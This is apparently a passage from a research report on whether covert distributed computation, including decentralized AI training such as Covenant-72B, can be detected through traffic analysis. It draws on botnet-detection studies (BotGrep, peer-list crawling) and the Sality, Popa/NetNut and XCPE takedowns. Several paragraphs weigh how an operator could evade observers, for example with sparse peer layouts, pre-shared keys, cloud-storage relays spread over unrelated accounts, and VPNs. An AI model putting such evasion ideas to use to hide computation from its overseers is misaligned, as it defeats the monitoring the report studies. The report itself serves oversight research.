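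*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) re-examined ET-BERT, which adapts a language model to network packets. In its original test, ET-BERT had to identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from. The test split packets at random between training and test data, so packets from one connection could appear in both. TCP numbers the data in each connection from a random starting point. If the training data contain packets from website A numbered around 3.1 billion, a test packet with a nearby number probably belongs to the same connection, and the model can give the right answer without learning anything about website A.

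ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 28.0% when Zhao and colleagues kept each connection entirely in either the training set or the test set. Four similar models scored between 37% and 44%. The researchers' own model, which reads only packet headers and ignores the encrypted bytes, reached 77%, but a much simpler method did as well or better.

In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the encrypted bytes contain usable patterns. They removed all readable information from packets from ten websites and gave the packets to two models, ET-BERT and YaTC. They then replaced the encrypted bytes with a constant, leaving only their length, and finally with random values.

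| Input | ET-BERT accuracy | YaTC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real encrypted bytes | 12% | 30% |
| Constant bytes of the same length | 12% | 39% |
| Random bytes of the same length | 12% | 30% |

The traffic classifiers ET-BERT and YaTC averaged 91% and 93% accuracy on their original input. Scrambling addresses, ports, website names and connection-specific details reduced this to 59% and 68%, compared with 10% for guessing. The encrypted bytes were no more useful than random ones, and YaTC did better without them because it could rely more on packet length.

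Wickramasinghe and colleagues also found that several popular collections of "encrypted" traffic were mostly unencrypted. In the best-known VPN collection, their script recognised no encryption protocol in 98.9% of connections. The script may have missed tunnels that used unusual protocols, but the collection still differs greatly from the modern web, where over 93% of the pages people loaded in Chrome were encrypted by October 2024.

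These critiques refute the claim that a model can detect patterns in well-encrypted content, but not the claim that it can classify traffic by size and timing. Wickramasinghe and colleagues confirm that length is informative. An investigator could legitimately use some of the features they count as shortcuts. If a server's address is already known, seeing it in a flow record is good evidence of contact, although a model that has memorised addresses won't identify a new server.

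Duplicates also make the simple classifier's results less convincing. Jerabek and colleagues found that half of the 12 collections they examined would shrink by more than half if each distinct sequence of packet sizes and directions appeared only once. This repetition partly reflects real traffic, since apps send the same requests repeatedly, but it also means that high scores can come from recognising exact repeats. In most of these tests, moreover, every connection belongs to one of the services in the training data. A private program would belong to none of them, so the classifier would label it as whichever known service it most resembled.

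### The price of concealing the pattern

Tor hides a user's destination from the home internet provider, but an observer who can see both ends of the connection can look for matching patterns. If a household sends bursts of data to its first relay at 2:10, 2:17 and 2:31, and a server receives bursts of similar size from a last relay a fraction of a second after each, the two are probably communicating. Das, Meiser and colleagues (2018) note in a poster on the limits of anonymity networks that Tor attracts users by keeping delays and extra traffic low, and that researchers have repeatedly shown it to be vulnerable to this kind of correlation.

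Other anonymity systems can have the same weakness as Tor. *Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2017) proves that a communication system can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low delay and little extra traffic. The proof assumes an observer who watches the entire network without interfering with it. Strong anonymity means that this observer has only a negligible chance of telling the possible senders or recipients apart.

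A simplified example shows why the three conflict. Ten thousand users take turns sending messages through a relay, one message per second in total. All messages are the same size, and the relay delivers them in random order. When a message arrives, the observer knows that its sender sent something within the relay's maximum delay. For all 10,000 users to remain possible senders, each must have sent at least one message within that time, even if it was only a dummy that the relay discards.

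| Longest delay | Messages sent per second | Dummies per real message |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 10 | 9 |
| 10 seconds | 1,000 | 999 |

Users who can wait almost three hours need no dummy messages, but those who want delivery within ten seconds need 999 for every real message. Without dummy messages, each message delivered that quickly would have only ten possible senders. Das and colleagues later considered systems whose users cooperate to protect one another, and concluded in *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (2020) that cooperation does not remove the conflict between anonymity, delay and dummy traffic.

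Das and colleagues do not discuss hidden computation, but their result suggests that some kinds could conceal their contacts with much less extra traffic than others, depending on how much data they exchange and how long they can wait for it. A search for an encryption key, or a language model working through a prepared list of questions, exchanges little data and can wait hours for it, so it could in principle have strong anonymity with little extra traffic. Pooled mining also exchanges little data, but its jobs expire too quickly to allow long delays.

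Low-communication training tolerates some delay but moves far more data. Each Covenant-72B peer uploaded about 134 gigabytes a day. Twenty such peers would be indistinguishable from 10,000 other users only if each of those users uploaded as much, about 1.3 petabytes a day in total. Longer delays wouldn't help, because the peers' daily totals would still stand out.

The theorem assumes the strongest possible passive observer. A single internet provider sees much less, so a computation might escape its notice with less overhead than the theorem implies. But strong anonymity conceals only who communicates with whom, so the provider could still see that a customer was using an anonymity network.

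### When having no recognisable form is suspicious

TLS encrypts content but leaves a recognisable structure around it, so an observer can tell that a connection uses TLS. Some tools for evading censorship instead encrypt everything from the first byte, so their traffic looks random and matches no known protocol. In November 2021, users in China began reporting that connections through these tools no longer worked. Anonymous, Bock and colleagues (the first author withheld their name) tested the national filter over the following weeks by sending random data between computers inside and outside the country.

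They found that the filter was blocking traffic because it looked random. It let through common protocols it recognised, including TLS, and blocked much of what remained. It didn't need a list of forbidden programs or have to contact the suspected server first.

The filter's operators applied this rule only to connections from China to a few popular foreign hosting companies. Anonymous and colleagues think they may have done so to avoid blocking too much innocent traffic. People who evade censorship often rent servers from such companies, so the restriction raises the base rate of evasion among the connections examined. An observer looking for a hidden computation could narrow the search in the same way, but random-looking traffic would show only that someone was using an unusual protocol, not that several machines were sharing a task.

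## Peer-to-peer and indirect designs

Encrypting a machine's traffic doesn't hide the addresses it contacts, but an operator can choose which machines contact each other. The second half of premise 3 is that the coordination signature persists despite such choices, even in designs with no central server.

### Three layouts

If 100 machines sharing a task all report to one server, 100 pairs of addresses are in contact. If every machine contacts every other directly, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Most peer-to-peer networks keep far fewer links, and with ten neighbours per machine there would be 100 × 10 / 2 = 500. The machines can also exchange data by leaving it with a third party, such as a cloud storage company, in which case there are again 100 pairs.

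| Layout | Pairs in contact | Observer of one line | Observer of many lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server: machine → server ← machine | 100 | Repeated contact with one address, often an obscure one | Lines that all meet at that address |
| Peer-to-peer: machine ↔ machine | 500 to 4,950 | Contact with many unrelated addresses, often those of households | A dense web of links with no centre |
| Third party: machine → storage company ← machine | 100 | Contact with a company that many other customers use | Lines that meet at the company, along with those of its innocent customers |

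A peer-to-peer design removes the central server that every machine contacts, but it gives each observer more contacts to record. Suppose one internet provider serves ten of the 100 machines. With a central server, the provider's flow records contain the server's address and nothing about the other 90 machines. If each machine instead has ten randomly chosen neighbours, the records contain the addresses of about 60 of the other 90. The provider still has to separate these contacts from the ten households' other traffic.

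### Finding the web of contacts

Nagaraja, Mittal and colleagues (2010), in *BotGrep*, tried to find peer-to-peer botnets using only a list of which addresses had contacted which. Their method relies on a property called fast mixing. In a fast-mixing network, if a walk starts at one machine and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen contact, its position soon has almost nothing to do with where it started.

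This happens in one of the tested botnet layouts, which has 10,000 machines that can be numbered 0000 to 9999. Each machine links to the ten whose numbers result from dropping its first digit and adding a new last one, so machine 1234 links to 2340 through 2349. Four random steps along these links replace all four digits, after which the walk is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000 machines.

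Botnet operators like peer-to-peer layouts in which random walks mix quickly, because a command can reach every machine in a few hops. Random walks through ordinary traffic mix more slowly. For example, a walk from one household might pass through a local school's website to another household in the same town, so its position after four steps would still depend on where it began.

BotGrep uses this difference in three stages.

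1. It starts short random walks from every address and calculates the probability qᵢ that a walk ends at address i. It divides this by dᵢ, the number of contacts that address has. Where the walks have mixed, qᵢ/dᵢ is nearly the same for every address, so BotGrep groups addresses with similar values.
2. It runs further walks within a group and removes addresses that are only loosely attached to the rest, repeating this as necessary.
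3. It stops when the remaining addresses have similar numbers of contacts, walks among them spread evenly, and no small set of links holds the group together.

In one test, the researchers added the links of the 10,000-machine botnet to a day of traffic from Abilene, the American university network. The traffic involved 104,426 nodes, each a block of up to 256 addresses. The first stage produced 17,576 candidates. Three rounds of the second stage reduced these to 10,143, of which 9,905 belonged to the botnet, a precision of 98%.

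The high base rate in that test favored BotGrep, since nearly a tenth of the nodes belonged to the botnet. But BotGrep also did well at a much lower base rate. In an artificially enlarged network of 30 million nodes, it found over 99% of a botnet of 100,000 and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of the other nodes, or roughly 3,000. About 97% of the nodes it flagged were therefore bots. The number of mistakes depended on the size of the botnet rather than on the number of innocent nodes, which makes the base-rate problem much less severe.

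BotGrep can also work with an incomplete view. Nagaraja and colleagues estimated that 60% of the paths between machines in the Storm botnet crossed the networks of the largest backbone providers. When they removed 40% of the links from their artificial botnets, BotGrep still found over 90% of the machines. Because providers may not want to share their records, the researchers designed a way to run the random walks on encrypted data. They estimated that the initial computation for 30 million addresses would take about 17 million seconds (200 days) on one processor, though many machines could share the work.

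These tests used artificial botnets placed in real traffic. Nagaraja later combined analysis of the links between machines with analysis of their behaviour, tested the method on traffic from real peer-to-peer botnets, and again located most of the infected machines.

BotGrep finds peer-to-peer networks in general, so it also finds file-sharing networks. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest sampling each group it finds and checking whether the members appear unusually often on lists of spammers or in traps set for malware. This check would probably miss a hidden computation that attacks nobody. Knowing a few members in advance helps more. In one test, starting the random walks only from known members cut the false-positive rate to about a quarter.

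An operator could choose a layout that mixes slowly, but the botnet would then break apart more easily. In the Abilene traffic, BotGrep still found 99% of the 10,000 machines in a layout designed to be hard to detect, though with about four times as many false alarms as for the other layouts. That layout also held up much worse when machines were lost. This trade-off matters to a criminal whose machines disappear whenever their owners clean them. A developer with a few dozen reliable sites would need less resilience and could keep the links sparse.

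### Contacts in common

The manager of a single network sees only a small part of a peer-to-peer botnet's connections, but can check whether two local machines contact the same outside addresses. If a botnet has P reachable members and each infected machine contacts m of them at random, two infected machines share m²/P contacts on average. If m is 100, they share ten contacts when P is 1,000 but only 0.1 when P is 100,000. In the larger botnet, the method fails unless the manager watches for longer or has many infected machines to compare.

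Uninfected machines also have contacts in common, such as Google and Apple, so a detector has to isolate peer-to-peer traffic first. Zhang and colleagues did this in studies published in 2011 and 2014. They discarded connections to addresses that a machine had looked up by name, because members of a peer-to-peer network usually get addresses from one another. They then looked for programs that ran nearly as long as the computer was on, because a botnet's program runs all the time, while people tend to open file-sharing software when they want a file. Finally, they compared the remaining machines' contacts and traffic statistics.

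Encrypted DNS would hide the name lookups from an internet provider, and a botnet that varied its traffic at random would spoil the statistical comparison. In *PeerHunter*, Zhuang and Chang (2017) group peer-to-peer machines into communities, mainly by the contacts they share, then judge each community's behaviour as a whole.

### Joining the network

An investigator who has a copy of the program can also find a peer-to-peer botnet without monitoring anyone's internet connection. Each machine keeps a peer list of some other members' addresses and has to share parts of it so that the network can survive when machines leave. In *SoK: P2PWNED* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues used these shared lists to measure the botnets active in November 2012.

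They worked out each botnet's protocol and collected addresses in two ways. A crawler asks known members for their peer lists, contacts the machines on those lists and repeats the process. A sensor poses as a member and waits for others to contact it. The table gives the number of addresses each method found in 24 hours.

| Botnet | Crawler, all addresses | Crawler, addresses that replied | Sensor |
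|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, largest network | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 |

The crawler missed most machines infected with Sality because a home router normally blocks connections that start outside its network. An infected machine behind such a router can contact other members, but they cannot contact it first, and Sality kept such machines off its peer lists. The sensor found them because they contacted it. ZeroAccess listed machines whether or not they accepted outside connections, so the crawler and the sensor gave similar totals.

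These are counts of addresses rather than machines. Zeus gave each machine a permanent identifier, and the sensor recorded about 140,000 identifiers at 193,495 addresses. In a single day, 19% of the identifiers appeared at more than one address, because providers reassign addresses and people move their laptops. Machines that share an address cause the opposite error, because they are counted as one.

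An investigator can join a peer-to-peer network only if it accepts unknown members. Rossow and colleagues argue that botnets can't authenticate their members securely, because this would require a central authority. A developer who controls all the sites in a hidden computation could avoid the problem by giving each site a secret key in advance. An investigator with a copy of the program but no key would then learn much less by trying to join.

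### Sality: visible for years, hard to shut down

Sality illustrates the difference between detecting a peer-to-peer network and stopping it. It appeared in 2003 and became peer-to-peer in 2008. According to *Peer Pressure* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, it spread by attaching itself to other programs on shared folders and removable drives. Its only function was to install other malware, which sent spam, stole passwords or flooded websites with traffic. For the last eight years, it mainly installed a tool that replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with the operator's own, so that victims paid the operator instead of the intended recipient. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000.

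Infected machines passed one another signed lists of web addresses from which to download new malware, so the operator did not need a permanent command server. If the police removed a website, the operator could circulate a new list. Europol, the European Union's police agency, called such a structure "particularly resilient and difficult to dismantle", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, wrote that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime. But according to Europol's statement, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), investigators had linked more than 11 million unique IP addresses to Sality, and the operator had access to at most about one million infected machines at the botnet's peak. By the time of the takedown,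 CrowdStrike counted just over 15,000 infected machines. If each received a new address every day, those machines alone could account for up to 5.5 million addresses in a year.

The takedown on 31 August 2026 used the peer lists. Every 40 minutes, an infected machine checked whether the peers on its list were still online. Those that answered gained reputation, while those that repeatedly failed to answer lost it and were eventually removed from the list. Sality accepted only commands digitally signed by its operator, so CrowdStrike could not order the machines to stop. But it accepted as a peer any publicly reachable machine that answered correctly.

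CrowdStrike first invalidated the entries for the publicly reachable infected machines that kept the network connected. It then filled the emptied lists with addresses of sinkholes, servers under its own control. Most infected machines sat behind routers or firewalls, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole during a routine check before it could clear their lists. At the same time, police took down the websites that supplied the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026) that it had seized domains in the United States, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

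Rossow and colleagues had anticipated much of this 13 years earlier. They got their own sensors onto the lists of many infected machines and found a flaw that let them invalidate the entries for trusted members. But they could exploit the flaw only on machines they could contact directly, and they concluded that Sality was "extremely resilient to sinkholing". Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote the paper, worked on the 2026 operation at CrowdStrike. He called it "the most complex botnet takeover we have ever done", according to The Next Web (2026).

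Sality's design therefore protected it from being shut down, but outsiders could still observe it. In 2012, researchers could record about a million of its addresses in a day, and Europol had been supporting work against it since 2017. The openness that let the network repair itself also let outsiders list its members and eventually cut them off. However, the researchers relied on copies of the program, so Sality's long exposure doesn't show that an internet provider could have discovered an unknown peer-to-peer network from flow records alone.

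The sinkholes have also centralised the botnet's traffic, since all the infected machines now contact CrowdStrike's servers. CrowdStrike has published one of the servers' addresses, and a single flow record of UDP traffic to it is enough to identify an infection. The malware is still on the machines, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, is working with internet providers to warn the machines' owners.

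### Direct links between home machines

Legitimate AI projects face the same obstacle as a crawler when they try to connect machines behind home routers. *Lattica* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gets around this obstacle for AI training and inference. A publicly reachable server helps two machines find each other, and both then send packets outwards at about the same time. Each router treats the other machine's packets as replies and lets them through. This technique, called hole punching, succeeded in about 70% of attempts, and Lattica sent the remaining traffic through relays.

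If 100 machines all tried to connect to each other at that success rate, about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs would connect directly and the rest through relays. Lattica encrypts the traffic in both cases. A relay hides the other machine's address from the provider, as a VPN does, but if many machines used the same relay, they would all connect to the same address, as they would with a central server.

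Direct links between households are not suspicious in themselves, since some games and video calls use them. Sustained heavy traffic would be more unusual. Between continents, Lattica handled about 110 messages per second of 256 kilobytes each, or roughly 230 megabits per second, close to the average traffic of a Covenant-72B peer. The test machines had 10-gigabit connections, so most homes could not match this rate. BotGrep's results may not apply to a group of 20 such machines, which would have only 190 links, because the smallest botnet in its tests had 100 members.

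### Exchange through cloud storage

Covenant-72B is a large language model trained over ordinary internet connections. Lidin and colleagues describe how the participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's commercial storage service, with no direct connections to each other.

1. Each participant uploads its update to its own storage area, called a bucket. All participants know where the buckets are.
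2. A validator, a program that checks contributions, reads the updates and scores them by how much they improve the model. It also checks that participants are using the data assigned to them.
3. The validator selects the best updates for that round.
4. Every participant downloads the selected updates from the buckets and applies them to its own copy of the model.

The participants coordinated through a public blockchain and were not trying to hide. The storage design let them work without connecting to one another and upload at slightly different times, which would also help a secret project.

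A participant's internet provider would see encrypted traffic between that participant and Cloudflare. No flow record would contain another participant's address. BotGrep would find no peer-to-peer network, because every path between participants runs through Cloudflare, which a great many innocent customers also contact. Blocking or investigating everyone who contacts Cloudflare would therefore be useless.

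The amount and timing of the traffic remain visible. A participant moves over two terabytes a day, with a burst about every 21 minutes. Cloud storage does change the balance between uploads and downloads. When machines exchange data only with one another, the group's total uploads equal its total downloads. With cloud storage, each participant uploads its update once and downloads about 16 others, so its traffic looks more like that of a customer who downloads a lot.

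An observer of many lines could look for bursts that occur together, since all participants must finish a round before starting the next. But a typical round had only about 17 contributors. If they used different providers, each provider might see only one unusual line and have nothing to compare it with.

Cloudflare would be much better placed to detect the computation. It can see which account stores each file, how large the file is, when it arrives and which addresses download it. In an average round, 17 accounts would each store a new file of about two gigabytes, and the other 16 contributors would download it. That makes roughly 270 downloads per round and 18,000 a day, all within the same small group. Cloudflare's access records would therefore show the same pattern of contacts that a peer-to-peer design would create between the participants' own addresses.

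The signature has therefore moved to the storage company's traffic, and encrypting the updates would not hide it from the company. Someone who joined the project, as Rossow and colleagues joined botnets, could list the buckets but would not learn the participants' internet addresses from that list, so only the storage company would have both the list and the addresses.

Criminals already deliver commands through third parties in a similar way. The operators of Glassworm, a botnet that stole software developers' passwords, used a blockchain, the file-sharing network BitTorrent, Google Calendar and rented servers. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver disrupted all four channels at once in May 2026. A victim's internet provider would have had little reason to suspect a visit to Google Calendar, but Google could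 examine the calendar itself.

A developer who wanted to hide from the storage company could spread the files over several companies, use unrelated accounts and download through VPNs. With five companies, each might see only a fifth of the data, and they would have to compare records to reconstruct the group. But the access provider would still see the same two terabytes a day on each participant's line.

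## Who can see the traffic, and cooperation with internet providers

Premise 4 is that someone can see the coordination signature and is permitted to look for it. Many companies each see part of a dispersed computation. Cloudflare could have seen all of Covenant-72B's participants, while a participant's own internet provider might have seen unusual traffic from only one customer. The law limits what these companies may record and whom they may tell.

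### What each observer sees

Suppose 1,000 machines in 1,000 homes take instructions from one rented server, and the households are spread evenly over 100 internet providers.

| Vantage point | Machines visible | Detail available |
|---|---|---|
| Home router | 1 | Which device in the home is responsible |
| Access provider, which connects the home | About 10 | Flow records for each household, often sampled |
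| Backbone carrier, which links other networks | Those whose route to the server crosses its cables | Sampled flow records |
| Cloud company that hosts the server | All 1,000, as addresses | Flow records and the customer's account |
| Security company | Anywhere from none to nearly all | Depends on what it has captured, bought or received from others |

The Popa botnet, which the FBI and several companies disrupted in July 2026, was visible from most of these positions. It consisted mainly of television streaming boxes whose software turned them into residential proxies, which relay strangers' traffic through a home connection so that it appears to come from that household.

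Plume, which manages home networks for internet providers, saw the botnet from inside the home. Its operations centre noticed some devices sending abnormal amounts of data and traced the traffic to a streaming box called SuperBox. Plume's *SuperProxy* reports tens of thousands of connection requests per device per day, to thousands of destinations. Close to 10,000 of the boxes were active among Plume's users. Plume had a router's detailed view of the traffic in many homes, which a single household or an ordinary provider would lack.

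The host of a website receiving the traffic saw many more machines, but only briefly. In May 2026, machines at about 1.35 million addresses copied pages from the site of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism. Qurium (2026), which hosts the site, found that the addresses belonged to more than 7,300 separately run networks. The average was about 185 addresses per network, but large providers would have had far more and many small ones only a few.

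Lumen, an American backbone carrier, analyses over 200 billion flow sessions a day and claims visibility into 99% of public IPv4 addresses, according to Network World's *Lumen* (2026). It doesn't necessarily see all the traffic from those addresses, because some of a household's connections may take other routes or end at servers inside its internet provider's own network. Lumen could still count the members of the Popa botnet. It saw between 1.5 and 2.5 million addresses a day in contact with 250 to 300 controlling addresses, one of its engineers told the security journalist Brian Krebs (*‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm*, 2026).

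Jérôme Meyer of Nokia Deepfield, which sells traffic analysis to network operators, thought the botnet might be much larger. Krebs reports that Meyer was monitoring 26 of at least 359 relay servers and counted 750,000 addresses in 24 hours. Scaling up to all 359 would give over ten million. But Meyer also estimated that each relay served at least 35,000 devices at a time, or 910,000 for the 26 together, more than the addresses he counted all day. Some devices must therefore have used several relays at once or shared an address, so the true total could be far from ten million.

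Layer3 Intel tracks proxy networks by sending requests through them. Its *Measuring the NetNut takedown* reports about 1.2 million addresses an hour on the proxy service that used Popa, and 33 million over 30 days. Google (2026) put the network at two million devices or more. As with Sality, a month's count of addresses is a poor guide to the number of machines.

### Too few machines to compare

An access provider can miss a group even if its records are perfect. Suppose the 300 households from the earlier example, all contacting one server every ten minutes, are spread at random over 100 providers of equal size. Each provider has three of them on average. If providers investigate only when at least ten households behave alike, the chance that a given provider has enough to investigate is about 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 10%.

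The evidence comes from comparing the traffic of different machines, and most of these comparisons involve machines at different providers. If 300 machines are split evenly among 100 providers, each provider can compare only the three pairs among its own machines. Working separately, the providers can compare 300 of the 44,850 possible pairs, or 0.7%.

If ten providers pooled their records, they would together have about 30 of the households and would almost certainly pass the threshold of ten. Without sharing customers' names, each provider could report the server's address, how many of its customers' lines contacted that server, and the usual size and spacing of the contacts. Pooling would also combine the counts for thermostats of the same brand, so the threshold would have to rise as more providers joined. Each provider would also have to report servers that only two or three of its customers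 use, which would make a very long list.

Suppliers already pool some data across operators. Nokia publishes attack statistics drawn from more than 140 operators' networks. These statistics cover floods of traffic, which are much easier to recognise than a few kilobytes every ten minutes.

Companies can also share a single clue. Telekom Security (2026), part of Deutsche Telekom, was investigating suspicious sign-in attempts and shared some of the source addresses with a trusted group. Other members had seen similar activity, and someone in the exchange supplied the address of a command server. The investigators then searched flow records for machines connected to it.

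### Finding infected customers and getting them cleaned

Internet providers have been looking for botnets in flow records for about twenty years. *Wide-Scale Botnet Detection and Characterization* (Karasaridis, Rexroad and Hoeflin, 2007) describes a system at the American carrier AT&T. Like BotMiner, the system started from harmful activity. It took machines already suspected of scanning, spamming or attacking others, then searched their flow records for servers that many of them contacted. The researchers checked the alerts against the content of the traffic and estimated a false-positive rate below 2%.

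Finding an infected machine is only useful if someone then cleans it. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this with a Dutch provider in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*. They studied 220 customers with devices infected by Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment. Part of the study was a randomised trial with three groups:

- The provider put some customers in quarantine, where the connection led only to a page of instructions and a few permitted sites until they dealt with the problem.
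- It sent others an email with instructions.
- It did not contact the control group during the trial.

With quarantine, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days. Email had no observable effect compared with sending no message. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any notification, in the control group and two other networks, so quarantine raised the share that disappeared by 18 to 34 percentage points. Mirai is held in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. This may explain some of the spontaneous recoveries.

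Only 5% of the customers who had removed Mirai were infected again in the next five months, although vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory were reinfected within minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference. In telephone interviews, they found that many customers had run antivirus software on a computer to try to clean an infected camera.

The trial is better evidence about removing infections than about detecting them. The researchers found infections because Mirai, like Crackonosh, sends traffic to unused addresses, which a quiet computation would not do. Quarantine also relies on customers wanting the software gone, and a developer running a hidden computation on their own machines would switch to another connection.

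Japan's NOTICE programme, which began in February 2019, tries to find vulnerable devices before criminals do. A government research institute tries common passwords on devices across the country's internet addresses and asks providers to warn the owners of any it can enter. Parliament had to change the law first, because logging in to other people's devices was a crime. The government reported that the institute had examined about 90 million addresses by June 2019. Between 31,000 and 42,000 devices had a login prompt, but the passwords worked in only 147 cases. A parallel effort watched unused addresses for scans and sent providers between 112 and 155 warnings a day about devices that were already infected. Since April 2024, NOTICE has also covered devices with known software flaws.

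Backbone carriers now act against the command servers as well. Lumen can make its routers discard all traffic to a server's address. Network World reports that Lumen disrupted more than 5,000 command servers this way in 2025, including over 550 in four months that belonged to two related botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf. The servers' operators often set up replacements within hours and sometimes within minutes.

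Lumen has also tracked smaller groups of infected devices. Lumen's *Classic Rock* (2025) describes a criminal proxy network that the company tracked for over a year with the U.S. Department of Justice and the Dutch police. In an average week, about 1,000 infected devices contacted command servers in Turkey. For KadNap, a botnet of home routers, Lumen used backbone traffic to find that over 60% of the victims were in the United States. It blocked the control servers and planned to share the servers' addresses with other defenders. Michelle Lee, a director at Lumen, told Network World that such work used "all NetFlow metadata" rather than packet contents. Lumen sells security services based on this data, and readers can't tell from its count of disruptions how many botnets it missed.

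### NetNut and Popa

NetNut was one of the largest residential proxy services. It belongs to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq. Several research groups found Popa independently before connecting it to NetNut.

The Chinese security company XLab found Popa in 2025 by analyzing Vo1d, malware for Android television boxes that could download Popa as an extra component. XLab published nine of Popa's control domains. Plume's investigation began with excess traffic, and Qurium's began with the mass copying of its clients' websites. Qurium used XLab's published domains, old registration and hosting records, and a public collection of suspicious programs to find nearly 5,000 samples that communicated with 46 control domains.

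Qurium then ran one of these programs, a file-sharing application called MediaGet, on a test machine:

1. The machine contacted a domain that Popa used to distribute its devices among servers.
2. That domain directed it to one of more than 300 relay servers.
3. The machine registered and opened a lasting connection, the tunnel through which it would receive work.
4. Requests from strangers began to arrive for the machine to forward.

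The experiment showed what the connections were for, which flow records could not have shown. Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, examined the same software and saw traffic from NetNut's customers passing through it. Qurium also found that a NetNut co-founder had registered a company that advertised similar software. Qurium acknowledged that no single piece of its evidence would have been enough to link Popa to NetNut.

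Alarum told Krebs that the reports contained inaccurate claims and that its software shared bandwidth without compromising devices. The co-founder said his former company had sold the code years earlier and that neither he nor NetNut ran Popa. Synthient examined more than 20 applications that contained Popa and did not see a request for the user's consent in any of them.

The FBI had been investigating possible links between NetNut and Popa for more than a year (Claims Journal, *FBI Probes Whether Alarum Unit Is Behind Co-Opted Home Devices*, 2026). On 2 July 2026, the FBI and IRS criminal investigators seized hundreds of domains. Their notice thanked Google, Lumen, the Shadowserver Foundation and others (Krebs, *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*, 2026). Google disabled the accounts that NetNut had used for command and control, shared technical details with other companies and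 the police, and had Android's built-in protection disable applications containing the software. NetNut's main commercial site stayed online for a time, which some experts attributed to differences between registrars and jurisdictions (Poireault, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, 2026). Alarum said it would cooperate with the authorities.

By 5 July, the number of NetNut addresses that Layer3 Intel saw per hour had fallen by 99.92%. But 78.8% of the addresses seen on NetNut in its last two days appeared on another proxy network within the next two weeks. The equivalent figure for early June, when no takedown had occurred, was 86.3%. Layer3 Intel estimated that, of the whole month's 33 million addresses, the takedown had removed about 1.06 million (3%) more than normal turnover would have.

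Layer3 Intel is openly hostile to Google's campaign against proxies, and an address that reappears may have passed to another household. But its comparison with June sensibly allows for changing addresses, and the result fits Google's own warning that proxy operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors. Many boxes also have software from several proxy services. The seizures cut NetNut's connection to the devices but left the other services' software running.

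### XCPE

Four months later, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television set-top boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) reports that the manufacturer had built the malware into the boxes, and attributes the operation with high confidence to Videostrong Technology, a Chinese company. Videostrong sold access to criminals, who used the boxes for advertising fraud and residential proxies.

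When a box started up, it contacted a command server and waited for instructions through MQTT, a messaging system that many ordinary household devices also use. If the owner deleted the malware, the box reinstalled it from a protected part of its storage at the next restart (Muncaster, 2026, *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*).

Part of the investigation began with TV boxes bought from shops rather than with network data. In January 2026, Synthient had published research on the Kimwolf botnet, which spread through residential proxies to other devices in the same homes. The research interested the Motion Picture Association, the trade group of the big Hollywood studios, because people use TV boxes to watch pirated films. The two organisations bought popular models and took them apart. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports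 that Synthient found Videostrong's malware in boxes sold under another company's brand, MECOOL.

Google took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the boxes, and against those used by more than a dozen other malware families that Videostrong's customers had installed. These families had also spread by other routes, so Google estimates that the operation cut off at least ten million more devices. Google also banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices and tightened its checks on manufacturers. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) lists Google's partners as Japan's National Police Agency, Lumen, HUMAN Security, Plume, Synthient and TrendAI.

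The infected set-top boxes were in more than 200 countries. *Set-top box botnet hit more than 41 000 SA homes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that TrendAI found 41,651 of them in South Africa between June and October, about 3% of the total.

### How much the traffic contributed

| | NetNut and Popa | XCPE |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Raised the alarm at Plume and Qurium; let Lumen and Nokia estimate the size | Lumen and Plume took part, and Gibson lists "network visibility" among the partners' contributions |
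| Program analysis | Revealed control domains and the purpose of the connections | Revealed the backdoor and the programs it installed |
| Devices | Plume examined a SuperBox | Synthient and the studios bought and dismantled boxes |
| Legal and commercial power | Domain seizures, closed accounts, disabled applications | Action against domains and servers, ban on the manufacturer |

Traffic mattered most in the NetNut case, where two of the investigations began with it. That traffic was unusually conspicuous because a proxy exists to relay other people's data. A box that ran computations and reported only every few hours would have given Plume's operations centre no reason to look. For XCPE, the evidence investigators have described comes mainly from the devices and their software.

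Both cases suggest that botnets of this size can take years to find. Popa had been running for about four years and Videostrong had been selling infected boxes for several, even though carriers were already analysing flow records. Observers may have noticed some of the traffic earlier without knowing what it was. Traffic records became much more useful once researchers had the control domains and server addresses, because an observer could then count the devices that contacted them.

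### Incentives, missing records and borders

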